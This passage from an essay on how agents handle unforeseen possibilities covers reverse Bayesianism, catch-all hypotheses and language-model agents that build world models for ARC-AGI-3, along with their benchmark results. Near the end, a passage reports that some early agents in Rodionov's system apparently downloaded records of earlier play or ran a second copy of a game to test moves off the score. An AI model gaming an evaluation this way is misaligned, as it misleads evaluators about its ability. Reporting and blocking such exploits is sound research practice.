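Piermont also shows that if the evidence does not contain the whole of any old possibility, this rule lets the agent adopt almost any new probabilities, as long as anything that had a probability of zero keeps it. The parcel robot is in this position when it first learns that it is morning. Morning trips might be blocked or clear, so the evidence contains only part of each old possibility. The rule allows the robot to raise the chance of a block from 0.6 to 1 or lower it to 0.1.

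### When a new concept is evidence about the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then mentions a possibility you had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely relative to the two simply being good friends. But you were already aware of both of those possibilities, so reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of their probabilities fixed.

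Refinements can do the same. Suppose you are going to a cinema that is showing either a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language, and you think the two equally likely. It then strikes you that the language might be easy or difficult. You know that the owner has simple tastes, so you think it 80% likely to be easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. If 70% of the films in easy language are thrillers and only 30% of those in difficult language are, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. (The example is Steele and Stefánsson's, but the numbers are added here for illustration.)

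A defender of the rule could say that you already knew about the owner's tastes and should have drawn the conclusion earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have drawn it without the missing concept. Another defence is that the change happens in two steps, so that the ratios stay fixed while your awareness grows and then shift when you learn something. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing happens at the second step for you to learn from.

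That seems right about the person at the cinema but less so about a machine that keeps records. If the parcel robot has stored the time of every trip but has no variable that uses it, acquiring the concept "morning" lets it reinterpret the whole log. The second step is then a response to evidence the robot already had but could not use.

Mahtani (2021) uses two examples in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* to raise a deeper problem. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then you realize there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, and then learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. The table shows a natural response to each discovery,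 assuming the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2.

| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

At the start, "Bob" and "a tenant" both had a probability of 0.5. If both had to keep their ratio to "the landlord", they would stay at 0.5, so the probability of another tenant would have to be zero. The same argument would rule out Stonehenge.

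Steele and Stefánsson had suggested applying the rule only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between *A* and *B*. It is irrelevant if it is incompatible with both, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. This works for the singer. Another tenant is incompatible with both Bob and the landlord, so those two must stay equally probable, while the probability that some tenant is singing may rise to 0.6. But Stonehenge is also incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule requires these to stay equally probable, which would give a fair coin a 60% chance of landing tails.

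The two examples have the same logical form and the same starting probabilities, yet they call for different changes. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule is likely to give the right answer in both. She explains this by arguing that people already have attitudes to possibilities that have not occurred to them. Someone visiting what looks like shared accommodation for the first time would hardly be surprised to find another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of the possibility, so their reactions must differ because of something in their minds besides the probabilities they had consciously assigned.

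A causal model could help a machine by recording that the picture on a coin does not affect how it falls, but that the number of tenants does affect who might be in the shower. A robot that had stored those relations would have grounds for treating the examples differently, which it would lack if it had stored only the two figures of 0.5.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle that requires only the probabilities conditional on the old set of possibilities to stay the same. For refinements, that set covers everything the agent now considers, so the principle allows no change and the cinema example refutes it. They leave open whether it holds for expansions.

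### "Something else"

An agent could prepare for expansion by including a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", from the start. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that with a catch-all, all awareness growth is refinement, which means splitting existing possibilities into finer ones. Suppose you have a wrapped book that you think may be a novel or a collection of poems, and you have never heard of short stories. Your possibilities are "novel", "poems" and "other". When you learn about short stories, "other" splits into "stories" and a smaller "other", while "novel" and "poems" stay the same. Your awareness has grown because you can now distinguish things you used to lump together.

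On this view, the robot should have kept some probability in reserve. If it had started with 0.32 for "clear", 0.48 for "blocked" and 0.2 for "something else", discovering the fire door would have divided only the 0.2. The robot reached these same probabilities earlier by making room for the door. The catch-all moves the difficult choice of a number from discovery to design. De Canson does not take a position on whether the old ratios should stay the same after awareness growth.

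Critics object that nobody can say how probable a catch-all is, because nobody knows what it contains. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". De Canson replies that we often know something about a possibility without being able to describe it. If the friend who gave you the book loves experimental literature, the book is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many once-successful theories later failed has reason to expect that the right one has not yet been formulated. Familiar hypotheses can also be hard to judge. For example, you may have no idea whether this friend prefers novels or poems.

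The two sides' most basic disagreement is about what "not" means. De Canson holds that anyone who considers "a novel or poems" must also consider its negation, which covers every other possible book. Steele and Stefánsson define negation relative to the possibilities the agent is aware of, and doubt that an agent can make sense of a larger set whose members it cannot describe. They accept that an agent may use a catch-all but deny that rationality requires one. De Canson concedes that an agent can wrongly believe its list is complete, but treats this as one case of the general problem that real agents are not logically perfect. This reply is reasonable for readers and physicists, who usually know that there are things they have not thought of. A program is more likely to treat an incomplete list as complete, because its probabilities add up to one over whatever its designer listed.

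A catch-all also needs a likelihood, meaning the probability it gives to each observation, or conditioning cannot change its probability. Consider again the thermostat that someone has connected to a fan. Suppose its designer adds "something else" with a prior of 1%, leaves "cooler" at 1% and "heater" at 98%, and lets the catch-all predict rises and falls in temperature with equal probability. After five rises and five falls, the evidence favors the catch-all over either of the others by a factor of

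$$\left(\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.1}\right)^{5} \approx 165$$

and its probability is about 63%. After ten of each, it is above 99%. The thermostat no longer swings between two wrong answers. But "something else" does not reveal what the device is or whether it is worth switching on. The catch-all makes realizability true in name and works mainly as an alarm that tells a designer, or another part of the program, to look for a better hypothesis. It works so well here partly because a fan that only stirs the air really does produce rises and falls about equally often.

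### Doubting the old prior

Reverse Bayesianism preserves the old ratios, even though the agent formed them when it was aware of fewer possibilities. Schipper proposes a way for the agent to drop them. The agent holds several candidate priors, weights each by how much it trusts it, and acts on the one with the most weight. When its awareness grows, it extends every candidate by reverse Bayesianism, divides each candidate's weight among its extensions, and acts on the extension with the most weight.

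Suppose an agent gives 90% of the weight to a prior on which a block has a probability of 1/2 and 10% to a prior on which it is 2/3. It then becomes aware of a new distinction that splits both blocked and clear trips. The first prior may have many extensions that keep the probability of a block at 1/2 but divide it differently along the new distinction. If the agent considers ten of these and trusts them equally, each has a weight of 9%. If it considers only one extension of the second prior, that extension keeps the whole 10%, and the agent now uses it because it has the most weight. The agent has followed reverse Bayesianism at every step, but an observer would see its probability for a block jump from 1/2 to 2/3.

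Schipper offers this both as a criticism of the simple rule and as a generalization for discoveries that overturn an agent's whole outlook. The mechanism does allow an agent to abandon its first prior, but it does so because the agent thought of more ways to extend that prior, even though nothing in the discovery counts against it. An agent that averaged over its candidates instead of picking one would have stayed at 0.517.

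To test whether people follow the rule, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2024), asked subjects in two experiments for their beliefs before and after an event they had not foreseen. The subjects did not depart systematically from reverse Bayesianism, although they made well-known errors in ordinary Bayesian updating. Ma and Schipper had earlier tested an assumption behind the rule, that becoming aware of new outcomes does not change people's attitude to risk, and could not reject it. But the new outcomes in their experiment were only extra prizes in lotteries, and Schipper warns that a discovery that changes someone's outlook might have a different effect. These findings don't settle what a machine should do, but they suggest that the rule is a natural default when the new possibility has no obvious bearing on the old ones.

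### Learning new concepts from an expert

All of these rules apply after the agent has become aware of something, so a working machine also needs a way to become aware of it. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent that starts without some of the actions and variables it needs. It learns from its own trials and from an expert who knows the problem. It represents what it knows as a network of causally linked variables, and it has to work out both the variables and the links.

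When the agent performs badly, the expert can point out a better action, which may be one the agent did not know it could take. If the agent cannot reconcile its experience and the expert's advice using the variables it knows, it must be missing a relevant variable, and it can ask the expert for help. It then adds the variable and estimates the causal links again.

For the parcel robot, the expert might be a porter who says that the corridor would have been faster on one trip and that the yard was the right choice on another. None of the variables in the robot's model differ between the two trips, so no model limited to those variables can make both remarks true. The robot can recognize that the trips must differ in some other way and ask how, without having to guess that the time of day is responsible.

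In the simulations, the agent converged on the best policy even when it began unaware of factors critical to that policy. Innes and Lascarides reported in a later paper, *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (2019), that such an agent converged faster if it kept what it had already learned when it discovered something new. This is a practical reason for conservative revision, whether or not rationality requires it. The method depends on an expert who already knows the missing concept, which is plausible in an office with a porter but much less so for a drone alone in a rainforest.

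### OPINE-World

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that looks for missing concepts without an expert's help. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, writes the world model as a computer program and revises it during play.

After each action, the system turns the screen image into a list of objects with types and properties. It stores what changed and compares the change with the program's prediction. If they differ, the system stops its current plan, collects a few related failures and has the language model rewrite the program until it reproduces every recorded step. Once the program fits the record, the system either explores or uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that should win a reward.

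To decide what to explore, the system keeps a ledger. Each row covers one type of object, one action and one context, such as what is nearby, and counts the effects that followed. From the counts, the system calculates a probability for each effect *e* and then a score for how unpredictable the row *j* is:

$$\hat{q}_j(e) = \frac{1 + C(j,e)}{m + n_j}, \qquad \eta_j = \frac{-\sum_e \hat{q}_j(e)\,\log \hat{q}_j(e)}{\log m}$$

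*C*(*j*, *e*) is the number of times the effect followed, *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of observations in the row, and *m* is the number of different effects. The score is 1 if all effects seem equally likely and approaches 0 as one effect becomes nearly certain.

In an example from Courtis and colleagues, the action "move right" changes the player's position six times and does nothing four times. With two possible effects, the score is 0.98. The games contain no randomness, so mixed effects in a well-sampled row suggest that the model is missing a distinction. The language model might propose the property "there is a wall to the right". This puts the six moves in one row and the four failures in another, and the average score drops to 0.59. The average would keep falling with more observations, since each row now has a single effect. The system accepts a proposed property only if it separates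 the recorded effects cleanly enough and is supported by enough observations.

The parcel robot's ten trips, six blocked and four clear, would make the same kind of row, and "morning" would split it the same way.

The system looks first for distinctions in rows that are unpredictable and well sampled. When exploring, it favors combinations of object and action that it has rarely tried or whose effects are still mixed. Once a new property explains a row's mixed effects, the system can explore elsewhere.

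A high score can have several causes, and the score alone does not distinguish them. The system may have grouped two kinds of object under one type, such as a movable block and a fixed wall, misread the screen, overlooked something hidden, or made too few observations. The system's older reports label the average score "ontology error", but Courtis and colleagues prefer to call it uncertainty because the cause could be any of these. The system has to try a new distinction and see whether it helps.

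The system was tested on the 25 public games. The benchmark's score is based on the number of actions an agent needs compared with the number people need.

| System | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Games completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | 160 | 20 |
| OPINE-World without the ledger | 58.2% | 126 | 12 |
| Best of the other systems compared | 63.7% | 146 | 14 |

The language model alone scored 1.5%. The developers reported these figures themselves and left out systems built on much stronger language models. One of those systems, from NVIDIA, has a reported score of 85.1%.

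Comparing the system with and without the ledger is the most informative test, because nothing else differs. Without the ledger, the system tended to repeat familiar sequences of actions and leave unexplained interactions untested. In one game it never properly learned what a button did, and a single gap like this can make a level impossible to finish. Random exploration did not make up for the missing ledger and often made things worse. In some games, though, the ledger led the system to investigate things that had nothing to do with winning.

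In separate tests on one demanding game, Courtis and colleagues found that it is a mistake to settle on concepts too early. When they forced the language model to organize its program by type of object, it sometimes chose the wrong types while it still knew little, and correcting them took a great deal of work. The system needed fewer actions and fewer rewrites early in learning when it kept notes in ordinary English. It could use the notes to record a suspicion, such as that a certain color might matter, before it had enough evidence to write a rule.

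The method depends heavily on the environment being deterministic. If ladders block a corridor at random on one trip in ten, the row for that corridor will stay mixed, and no property will separate the blocked trips from the clear ones. Courtis and colleagues say that random or continuous environments would require significant extensions. "A wall to the right" was new to the program but not to the language model, whose training data included many references to walls. OPINE-World therefore shows that an agent can detect a gap in its world model and fill it from a large stock of existing ideas. A concept missing from that stock would be harder to supply, though the ledger could still show where one was needed.

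## Choosing actions while the model is still being revised

An agent has to keep acting while it revises its model, and its actions determine what it can learn. For example, if the supplier goes out of business while the parcel robot is using the yard, the average trip through the corridor falls back to 3 minutes, but the robot can discover this only by taking the corridor when its model predicts a slow trip.

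### The price of a trial

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the corridor is back to its old state, and that a single trip would settle the matter, perhaps because a notice inside gives the supplier's schedule. If nothing has changed, the corridor takes 8 minutes on average, so the trial costs 3 minutes. If the corridor is back to its old state, the robot saves 2 minutes on the trial and on every later trip. With *N* trips remaining, including the trial, the trial pays when

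$$0.1 \times 2N > 0.9 \times 3$$

which means when *N* is above 13.5. For a general chance *p*, the threshold is 3(1 − *p*)/(2*p*).

| Chance that the corridor has recovered | Trips that must remain |
|---|---|
| 2% | 73.5 |
| 10% | 13.5 |
| 30% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 1 |

A delivery robot should test even unlikely possibilities if it has years of work ahead, but stay in the yard if it will be replaced next week. The chance that the supplier has left also grows while the robot stays away, so a trial that wasn't worthwhile in March may be by June. Decision theorists call the benefit of such a trial the value of information.

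The robot usually learns much less than this from one trip. A clear trip is only 2.25 times as likely if the corridor has recovered as if it hasn't, so it raises the probability of recovery from 10% to 20%. The robot would need four clear trips in a row before it expected the corridor to be faster than the yard. If it keeps trying the corridor until it meets a block, and returns there for good after four clear trips, the experiment is worthwhile only if at least 64 trips remain. A better rule would lower that figure, but never below 13.5, because no series of trips is worth more than knowing for certain whether the corridor has recovered.

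### Irreversible mistakes

So far, a bad trial has cost a few minutes and left the robot free to return to the yard. Suppose instead that workmen may have left a hatch open in the corridor, and that a trial has a probability *r* of wrecking the robot. It would then lose every later delivery. If each delivery is worth 20 minutes of somebody's time, the expected gain from the trial is roughly

$$0.2N - 2.7 - 20rN$$

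The possible loss now grows with *N*, just as the possible gain does, so a long future doesn't favor exploring here the way it usually does. If *r* is above 1%, the trial is never worthwhile, however long the robot has left to work.

The robot also can't learn *r* by experience, since it can't continue after the first accident. Even a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because a robot with a 1% risk of an accident per trip has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips safely. Most guarantees that a learning agent will eventually do well assume that it can recover from any mistake.

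Refusing every risky trial can also lead to losses. If the corridor has recovered but the robot never tries it, the robot wastes 33 hours over 1,000 trips without finding out. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested had similar losses in mostly safe worlds. Sometimes the robot can get evidence more easily, for example by looking through the door or asking the porter.

The agent can also try an action in its model before taking it. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, argues that an agent in an unfamiliar environment cannot rely mainly on trial and error, because each action may take time, lower its score or change the environment irreversibly, so it needs a model in which it can simulate actions and reject the bad ones. But a simulation can reveal only the dangers included in the model. If the model omits an open hatch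 in the corridor, the agent can't discover by simulation that it might fall through.

### How ARC-AGI-3 charges for exploration

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that OPINE-World played, penalizes exploration by counting every action. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and offers up to seven actions. The player must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. There are 25 public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps 55 "semi-private" games for its own tests and 55 private ones for a contest.

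The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. In a game with *L* levels, level *l* has a weight *w<sub>l</sub>* of 2*l*/(*L*(*L* + 1)), so the weights add up to 1. The agent's efficiency on a level, *e<sub>l</sub>*, is the human baseline divided by the number of actions the agent takes. If *W* is the total weight of the levels it completes, its score is

$$\min\Big(W,\ \sum_{\text{completed}} w_l\,\min(1.15,\ e_l^{2})\Big)$$ To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed the level.

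Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes 70 actions where people take 60, using the extra ten to explore, gets only 73% of the credit for that level. But later levels count for more, and an agent can earn up to 15% extra on a level by taking fewer actions than people do. In a game with six levels, an agent could take ten times as many actions as people on the first level and still score 100%, provided that it took at least 7% fewer on each of the others. The score therefore favors early exploration that helps on later levels, much as the value of a trial in the corridor depends on how many trips remain.

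An agent that loses can restart the level, which counts as one more action. Mistakes in these games therefore use up actions but do no permanent damage, so a good score is little evidence of how an agent would behave where a mistake could do permanent damage, such as near an open hatch.

### Official results and the effect of memory

The model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and submits its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is used for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The table gives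 scores on the semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step instead of revising its earlier understanding. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized old moves instead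 of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

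Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort with the adapter. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

The score does not include the cost of computation. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers earned about $13 per game they attempted. Astra in effect replaces some experience with computation, which is worthwhile when actions are slow or dangerous, but not for a parcel robot that could learn the same thing in an extra three minutes.

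Later results are higher still. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter in results released on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the accompanying contest with 72.56%. The contest's winning systems are open source and can run offline. The runner-up was 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

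### Schema

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness built around checking predictions. As in OPINE-World, a language model writes the world model as a program. Given an observation *o* and an action *a*, the program *P* predicts the next observation:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t,\, o_t,\, a_t)$$

The variable *z* holds information the program needs but the screen does not show, such as which object the player last selected.

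The language model first checks the program by replaying every recorded action and comparing the predictions with what happened. It then uses the program as a simulator to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a target, which may be the end of the level or a situation where it can test a doubtful rule. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time, checks each prediction, and cancels the rest at the first error.

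In one level of the game LS20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange. The key turned blue, so the harness stopped the plan. At that point the program reproduced 138 of the 139 recorded steps, and it reproduced all 139 after the language model added a rule for changing colors. A search of the revised program examined 795 distinct states and found a way to finish the level, and none of these simulated moves counted towards the score.

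Because the games contain no randomness, a single error shows that the program is wrong. The parcel robot can come across stray ladders unpredictably, so it would need more than one error before concluding that its model is wrong.

A word puzzle from another benchmark, DiG-bench, shows how the system decides when it knows enough to take a risk. The player has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. The player can make practice guesses without losing lives, but loses one for each wrong answer in the final quiz. The system first learned that "a" was acceptable and supposed that strings had to end in "a". When "ba" failed, it supposed that they had to start with "a" as well. Then "ac" passed, which ruled that out. It next supposed that a string needs more a's than b's. It tested this rule on "baa", "abba" and "cad", and the results all fit. It then answered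 all eight quiz questions correctly.

Across the 21 public DiG-bench games, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort lost 34 lives with Schema and 96 with a basic harness. Over three runs, it won an average of 19.3 games with Schema and 8.7 without.

The value of information also grows with the length of the task, as it does for the robot with many trips left. In MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms containing 100 gems, the system learned after about 2,600 actions that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new room, and every prediction was correct. It had collected 33 gems after 27,819 actions. The top 50 human players collected a median of 29 and took an average of about 66,000 actions. After 20,673 actions, Schema had 30 gems, and the same model in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent,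 had 23.

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Schema raised the score of every model that Zeng and colleagues tried. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Anthropic's own coding harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% and 45.4%, respectively. Each of these scores came from a single model. For an earlier claim, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the weaker games with a second model and kept the better score.

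To find out which parts of the harness matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested each version with Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search within the program | 59.2% |
| Prose in place of a program | 58.8% |
| No checks while a plan runs | 52.4% |

The worst result came from running plans without checking the predictions at each step. In LS20, the player's energy runs down and yellow stations refill it, but each station works only once. The version without checks assumed that it could reuse them and committed to a plan of 43 actions. On the first action, the station vanished when the player left it, which showed that the assumption was wrong. The agent still carried out the other 42 actions, returned to the empty spot and ran out of energy. Across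 the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction in the same plan. Checking each step would limit how many actions the agent bases on a false assumption, though it would not make a used station work again.

Without replay, a revision that fixed a problem on level 3 of one game broke the rule for level 1, and the program then correctly predicted only one of 16 steps it had previously got right. Without search, the agent entered a level with a program that passed all 252 checks, but planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

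The exact differences are less certain than they appear in the table. In the main evaluation, the full system with the same language model averaged 84.8% on these ten games, almost 12 points more than in the comparison. Zeng and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is larger than the change from removing the replay step.

### Rodionov's four variants

Rodionov had already built a similar system that kept its model as a Python program, simplified it, checked it against past observations and stopped plans when a prediction failed. It scored 58.1% with GPT-5.5, but it was unclear from this design which of these features helped. To find out, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding agent.

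The textual version had to keep a written description of the game. The executable version also had to maintain a program, in any form, that modeled the game. A third version received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth received the same prompts, a fixed layout for the program, and tools to check whether the program reproduced every recorded screen exactly. The table gives their scores on the 25 public games. The tests with GPT-5.6 Sol came later and used an updated system.

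| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | not tested | not tested | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | not tested | not tested | 98.8% |

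The version with verification scored highest in every row, but the textual version beat the plain executable version in three of the four rows that include both. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator distracted the agent from solving the game. Using a better language model or more reasoning usually made a larger difference than the choice of version. At the highest effort tested for each model, the advantage of verification over text fell from 13 points with GPT-5.4 to between 2 and 3 points with the two newer models. However, the advantage did not shrink steadily, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the textual version already scored close to the maximum.

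In the main study, the verified version also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual version completed every level in 10,111 actions and the verified version in 7,758, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. Whether saving 2,353 actions justifies more than three times the computation depends on how important it is to use fewer actions.

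Each score comes from one attempt at each game, and attempts vary widely. In one game, the verified version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored under 5%, while the textual version scored over 90%. One failure of that size lowers the average over 25 games by about 3.4 points, which is more than the difference between the two versions in that row.

### Why the two studies differ

Replacing the program with prose lowered Schema's score by 14 points, whereas Rodionov's textual agents often did as well as those with a program. The results differ partly because "prose" means different things in the two studies. Rodionov's textual agent could still run Python and write short programs when it needed them, but it did not have to maintain a complete simulator. Schema's replay, search and step-by-step checks all run the program, so the version without one presumably lost them too.

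Strong models may also write programs without being told to. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others to handle fighting and moving patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened. Requiring an agent to keep a program adds little if the agent will write one when it is useful.

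The two studies also tested different kinds of checking. Schema's harness automatically stops a plan at the first wrong prediction. Rodionov's verified version had a program that could do this, but none of the prompts mentioned it, and the agent had to run the other checks itself. Rodionov's study therefore did not test automatic stopping, the feature whose removal hurt Schema most. Schema's comparison also used only ten demanding games, while Rodionov's averages include easy games that almost any version can finish.

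An unchecked program may be worse than written notes, because an agent can carry out a long plan from it before noticing a mistake. Schema scored 58.8% with prose and 52.4% with a program whose plans ran unchecked, and Rodionov's plain executable version often did worse than text. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them, but the stranded player in LS20 shows how an unchecked plan can go wrong.

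### When to stop improving the model

A more accurate model does not necessarily lead to better actions. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared four ways of using a world model on the public games, all with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first, the agent maintained no program. In the second, it wrote the program itself. In the third, it could ask a separate builder to write or repair the program, and in the fourth, any failed check triggered a repair automatically.

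Automatic repair produced programs that reproduced the games much more accurately, but the agent using it scored 83.1%, while the agent that chose when to ask for help scored 88.5%. These are single runs, so the five-point difference may not be reliable. Lehmann and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. A program can reproduce every recorded screen without identifying the aim of the game, and improving the program may not change the agent's next move. They argue that an agent has to decide when to build, repair, use or ignore its model.

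The parcel robot has the same choice on a smaller scale. A better estimate of how often ladders block the corridor is worth obtaining only if some possible answer would change the robot's route, so it has no value if the robot is certain to use the yard for the rest of its working life.

### The trouble with public games

Most of these comparisons use the 25 public games, which have been available since March 2026. A model that saw discussions or solutions of a game during training may remember its rules instead of discovering them. Rodionov raises this concern about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both released after the games. He hid the benchmark's name from his agents and cut off their internet access, but a model might still recognize a game from the screen.

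The concern is stronger for some results than others. Zeng and colleagues list training data cutoffs before March 2026 for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The training data of Claude Opus 5, with which Lehmann and colleagues report a perfect public score, extend to May. The concern is weaker for Schema's results on DiG-bench and MazeBench, because both benchmarks appeared months after Astra's training data ended in April.

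Agents can also find ways to learn about a test environment without using scored moves to explore it. In early versions of Rodionov's system, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of earlier play, and another appears to have started a second copy of its game to try out moves without affecting its score. He blocked both methods and discarded the results.

Even without such leaks, designers can fit a system to the games they develop it on. Rodionov developed his first system mostly on LS20. The public games are also meant to be easier than the hidden ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. A near-perfect public score may therefore overstate how well an agent would do in a game that neither it nor its designers had seen.

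## Separating a change of belief from a change of goal

When an agent changes its behaviour, as the parcel robot did when it switched to the yard, an onlooker may not be able to tell whether its beliefs or its goal changed. If the agent's program stores probabilities and utilities separately, an engineer can look up what changed. Inferring this from the agent's choices is much harder, even if the agent still describes every outcome in the terms it used before learning.

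### What conditioning leaves alone

Call a description of the world a full outcome if it settles everything the agent cares about. An agent that maximizes expected utility has a probability *P*(*w*) and a utility *U*(*w*) for each full outcome *w*. The value of a proposition *A* is the average utility of the outcomes in which it is true:

$$V(A) = \sum_{w \in A} P(w \mid A)\,U(w)$$

When the agent learns *e*, conditioning replaces *P*(*w*) with *P*(*w* | *e*) and leaves *U*(*w*) unchanged. The value of *A* becomes *V*(*A* and *e*), which may be quite different from *V*(*A*).

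For the parcel robot, a 2-minute trip has a utility of −2 and a 12-minute trip −12, both before and after it learns about the pallets. But the value of taking the corridor falls from −3 to −8. Taking the corridor was only an instrumental goal, so its value was always an average that depended on the robot's beliefs.

Conditioning keeps only the utilities of full outcomes fixed, and it is hard to say what counts as a full outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's example of an outcome, "a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on the chances of cramp and drowning. Broome suggests that complete possible worlds could serve as outcomes, but no designer can list them.

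In practice, a designer stops at some convenient description of the outcome, and the utility assigned to it can later become wrong. Suppose the designers give "the parcel reaches the office by noon" a fixed utility of 10 because someone is usually there to open it. If the robot learns that the office now closes on Fridays, a Friday delivery should lose most of its value, but the robot will still assign it 10. It can't revise the number because the designers stored an average value as though it were a final goal.

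### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose the parcel robot has learned about the pallets and now puts the probability that the corridor is blocked at 60%. A second robot still uses the designers' figure of 10%, but somebody has changed its goal so that it counts a minute of travel 13.5 times as heavily when the corridor is blocked, perhaps because the office is busiest then.

| | Robot with a new belief | Robot with a new goal |
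|---|---|---|
| Probability of a block | 60% | 10% |
| Utility of a minute when the corridor is clear | −1 | −1 |
| Utility of a minute when it is blocked | −1 | −13.5 |
| Expected utility of the corridor | −8 | −18 |
| Expected utility of the yard | −5 | −11.25 |

The second robot's expected utilities are 2.25 times the first robot's, so both prefer the yard and agree about every other option, including bets. Suppose each is offered a bet that saves it a minute if the corridor is blocked and delays it by a minute if the corridor is clear. The bet has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the first robot and 0.1 × 13.5 − 0.9 = 0.45 for the second, so both accept. Someone inferring their beliefs from the bets they accept would conclude that both think the corridor has a 60% chance of being blocked.

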